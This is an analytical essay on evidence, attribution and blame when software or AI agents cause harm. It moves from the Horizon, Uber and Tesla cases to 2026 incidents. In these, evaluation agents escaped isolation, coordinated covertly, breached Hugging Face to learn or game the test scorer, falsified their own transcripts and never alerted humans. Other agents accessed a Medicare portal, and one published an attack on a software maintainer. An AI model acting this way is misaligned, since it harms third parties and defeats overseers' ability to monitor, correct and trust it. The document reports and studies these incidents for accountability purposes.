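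The Post Office relied on records from Horizon, its accounting system, to prosecute the people who ran its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls in their accounts, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted hundreds of them of theft, fraud and false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

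Another cause was that the Post Office withheld information that would have cast doubt on its evidence. This made the presumption harder to rebut, because a branch manager had to point to evidence that Horizon was unreliable, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

The prosecutions also required courts to infer from a figure on a screen that money was missing, that the defendant was responsible, and that the defendant had acted dishonestly. A presumption that the computer was working supports at most the first inference. It cannot show who used an account or what that person intended.

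For AI agents, a court should ask whether the software records the relevant kind of event fully and accurately, rather than whether it was working correctly. A harness such as SWE-agent can work as designed and still leave tool calls out of its log, so the court needs evidence about the software's design as well as evidence that it had no fault. In January 2025 the British Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It wanted to distinguish software-generated evidence from everyday digital material such as text messages, because requiring expert proof for every message would bring back the burden that led to the 1999 repeal.

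In the United States, a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply to machine output that a party offers without an expert witness. If only an expert could have testified to the output, it would have to meet the same reliability test as expert testimony. The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. To take effect, the rule would need the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could still block it.

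The proposal would probably have little effect on a log entry that gives the time of an email, and it exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. It would matter more if a party used a model to read a log and name the step where an agent went wrong. Such a finding would have trouble passing the test without other support, because models often pick the wrong step.

### Two fatal crashes

Two American cases show how differently courts can use detailed records of a human and an automated system. The first concerns the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not decide liability, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software repeatedly reclassified her and never predicted her path correctly.

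The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. A camera inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and records from the streaming service Hulu showed that a television programme was playing on her phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to the programme and had been checking work messages on another phone. The Hulu records could not settle whether she was watching, because they showed only that the programme was streamed to her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, so no jury decided between the two accounts. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

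Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's assessment of risks, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Video showed Vasquez in the seconds before the crash, while the company's contribution was spread over months of decisions by many people. Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone, although the evidence of Vasquez's carelessness was much stronger than the evidence a click on an approval screen provides.

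The main dispute in *Benavides v. Tesla* was whether the manufacturer shared fault for a fatal crash. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he had not been watching the road. Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla was also at fault because of Autopilot's design and how the company had promoted it.

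The car had sent data about the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. According to The Washington Post, experts for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla found its own copy. The data helped the plaintiffs show the jury what the car had detected before the crash. The case illustrates the value of a second copy that the other side can examine, even though Tesla had designed the system that wrote both.

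In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these percentages add up to 100 and compare how badly each party behaved as well as what each caused. A criminal court could not have divided responsibility in the Tempe case this way, because a defendant is either guilty of an offence or not. Evidence of Uber's failings might have reduced Vasquez's sentence, but it could not have transferred part of her conviction to the company.

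### Standards of proof

The two cases also involved different standards of proof. A claimant in an English or American civil case generally has to show that a fact is more likely than not, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Some American rules set an intermediate standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, including Florida's rule for punitive damages. The jury in *Benavides* therefore needed stronger evidence to punish Tesla than to make it pay compensation.

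Suppose an investigator concludes from screen recordings and reading times that there is a 70% chance that the employee in the email case saw a warning about bank details. That could be enough for a civil court, but a criminal court should acquit her if the charge depends on her having seen it. If courts decided a hundred such cases against the employee, they would be wrong in about thirty of them. Many people would accept that rate when the issue is who bears a loss, but not when it is whom to imprison. (Courts do not usually put numbers on these standards, and 70% is itself only an estimate.)

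A complete record of what was said is not enough to assign blame, which also depends on intent. Krook explains that under English law, someone is guilty as an accessory to another person's crime only if they encouraged or assisted it and intended to do so. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot about his plan to kill the Queen, and it replied with encouragement. Krook thinks a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty. The chatbot could not be an accessory, even though its messages survive, because the law does not recognise a guilty mind in software.

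A firm's liability may not depend on anyone's state of mind, or even on identifying the person at fault. Suppose one of the two administrators who share an account carelessly gave an agent access to medical files. If the log shows only the account and nothing else distinguishes them, there is a 50% chance that each was the one who did it. That is not enough to find against either in a civil court, and far from enough to convict. But both work for the firm, and an employer is generally liable for what its employees do carelessly in the course of their work. A harmed patient could therefore win against the firm without proving which administrator was to blame.

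## What the records of the 2026 agent incidents established

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could read most of the agents' messages and much of their written reasoning. They learned far less about the people who designed, approved and monitored the test the agents were taking.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

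The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, the company had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its logs showed what had happened on its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events and attributed them to an autonomous agent system, but could not identify the model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the company analysed the logs with a model on its own hardware, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in them outside the company.

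OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. It had been testing whether agents could exploit flaws in software, using a test called ExploitGym, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the sequence of events. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems, but nothing yet connected that activity to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server.

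Attribution therefore took four days from the disclosure and nine from the start of the attack. The match is strong evidence because two companies had separately recorded the same details. OpenAI already had records of its agents' activity on 17 July, so the delay seems to have come less from missing records than from nobody knowing what to look for.

The first public reports were also incomplete. OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach argues that dated corrections are useful because they record what an organisation knew at each point.

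### What the outside investigators could see

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigation covered only those that used the board.

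The investigators had copies of the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were complete, they tried to trace 15 of the board's messages about the attack to the agents that had written them, and succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that roughly 30% could be traced, then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

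Financial auditors test completeness in the same way. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, but the two sets differ by far more than that. The investigators learned only from the fuller set that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of altered records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, where the log showed a command or result that was not the real one. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful alteration might have left no trace. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' findings, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and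 checking its claims was outside their remit.

### What the agents were trying to do

The accounts of motive also differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI likewise describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many agents believed their tasks were impossible, so they wanted a way to make a false solution pass.

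To find out why agents joined, the investigators had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that did so during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution or records of other attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. Most agents evidently had both motives, and the investigators had no time to check the classification carefully. An agent's written reasoning also may not be what produced its action, so the evidence supports only tentative claims about why the agents joined.

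There is better evidence that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds, because this does not require ranking their motives. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and investigators saw none that concluded it was part of the task. A search of the full set found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

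The transcripts also help show who instructed the agents. Their original instructions required them to use one specified flaw in their assigned target, so no person had told them to attack Hugging Face. Once on the board, they took assignments from one another. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. At least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but nothing connected the signature to a person with authority to approve the work.

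### How independent the investigation was

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code with a description deliberately written to sound harmless. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

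The investigation would score 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence for sharing a model with the audited system, whatever its other merits. That score seems too harsh for work that human researchers directed and whose weaknesses they published, though using the same model does risk a shared blind spot.

OpenAI also set the terms of access. It chose the dates in scope, could remove non-public information from the published report, and limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

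### The people who ran the test

The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, so most of the public evidence about human decisions comes from OpenAI, whose staff made them. OpenAI's report describes several of these decisions, but each account leaves out something an investigator would need to judge fault.

| Date | What people at OpenAI did | What is missing |
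|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping it was not required | Their reasons, and whether they had authority to stop it |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal server, took it offline and made repairs | Whether they knew about the June alert |
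| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | Who approved this, and on what information |

The on-call advice is the easiest of these decisions to blame because it is specific and came two weeks before the attack, so it is a likely moral crumple zone. Whether the staff were careless depends on what they had seen and what they were allowed to do, but the report devotes only one sentence to their advice. The person who let the tests resume on 7 July knew or could have found out about a much more serious compromise.

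Different groups at the company also knew different things. The June responders had linked the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board in early July. Each group may have an excuse that the company as a whole lacks, because its staff together knew that agents were communicating, that they had broken through internal controls, and that the tests were starting again.

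The designers' part is harder to assess. OpenAI deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it gave some agents far more time to reason than its public products allow. It later found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit as intended. Someone planning the run could therefore have expected many agents to face a task with no legitimate solution. OpenAI does not state whether anyone considered this beforehand. It also would not have been obvious that stuck agents would attack another company.

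Early on 12 July, during the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them, but could not identify it. This gap in the record could matter for the monitors, because if a person stopped the agents, that person might have noticed something wrong a week before the alert of 19 July. If an automatic limit or a crash stopped them, the stop would not be evidence of what anyone knew.

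Some of OpenAI's statements count against it and are more credible for that reason. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Other statements help OpenAI, such as its claim that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The outside investigators did not test this claim. Even if it is true, it raises the question of why OpenAI, which was already monitoring reasoning in its internal coding work, had not extended this to all its research tests.

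OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause an activity or isolate a system after such an incident. This suggests that authority was unclear in July, but it does not prove that the uncertainty affected any particular decision. The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That belief is consistent with the evidence, but OpenAI could still have been careless.

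According to The Decoder, METR has said that a fuller investigation would trace the misbehaviour back to the models' training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. This would mostly explain the models' behaviour. To decide whether a member of staff was at fault, an investigator would also need the alerts that person received, the messages they exchanged and the record of who approved the restart.

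### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to report access to Australia's Medicare portal. The access happened on 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not discover it until August. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after the discovery.

The first delay was in detecting the access, and the agents' logs might show whether there was anything to notice in June. The second began once OpenAI knew. Explaining it requires knowing who learned of the access, what they thought had happened and who decided when to tell the government, which even a complete agent transcript would not show. A parliamentary hearing on 6 October provided a forum, in Bovens's sense, for asking these questions.

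In the Hugging Face case, the victim had detected the attack and published a notice, which OpenAI could compare with its own files. When only the party whose agent caused an incident notices it, how soon the incident is attributed depends on that party's own searches and its willingness to report the results.

### An agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026 an AI agent's exchange with a software maintainer was public from the start, but the agent's operator was unknown. As Willison (2026) describes, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the request, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described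 the agent as "of unknown ownership".

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human intervention. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, and he apologised.

An anonymous admission carries little risk for its author, and his denial that he ordered the post is in his own interest. The public record would look the same if he had asked for the attack or written it himself. 404 Media calls the agent "alleged" and points out that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, much human activity had passed for AI behaviour. The operator's instructions to the agent and its original logs could help settle the matter, especially if someone other than the operator held a copy.

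The operator's defence also weakens his position on oversight. If he never read the post, he let an agent publish claims about a real person that nobody had checked. He is answerable for that choice even if he did not foresee the attack, and he may also have been careless. But Shambaugh cannot require him to answer anything further while the operator remains anonymous.

The following table compares what the evidence in each case settles.

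| Question | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Software maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Agents running two OpenAI models, as matching records from both companies confirm | An OpenAI agent; the dates alone do not identify the model | Apparently an AI agent, but its independence rests on the operator's word |
| On whose instruction? | No person ordered the attack, as far as the transcripts show; agents assigned work to each other | The dates do not show this | Nobody's, according to the operator |
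| Under whose oversight? | OpenAI's, but its report does not name the people who approved and monitored the runs | The dates do not show who was monitoring | Nobody's in practice, on the operator's account |
| With what fault? | OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier; the two reports do not settle any individual's fault | The delays call for an explanation but do not prove carelessness | Unsettled, though leaving the agent unchecked suggests carelessness |
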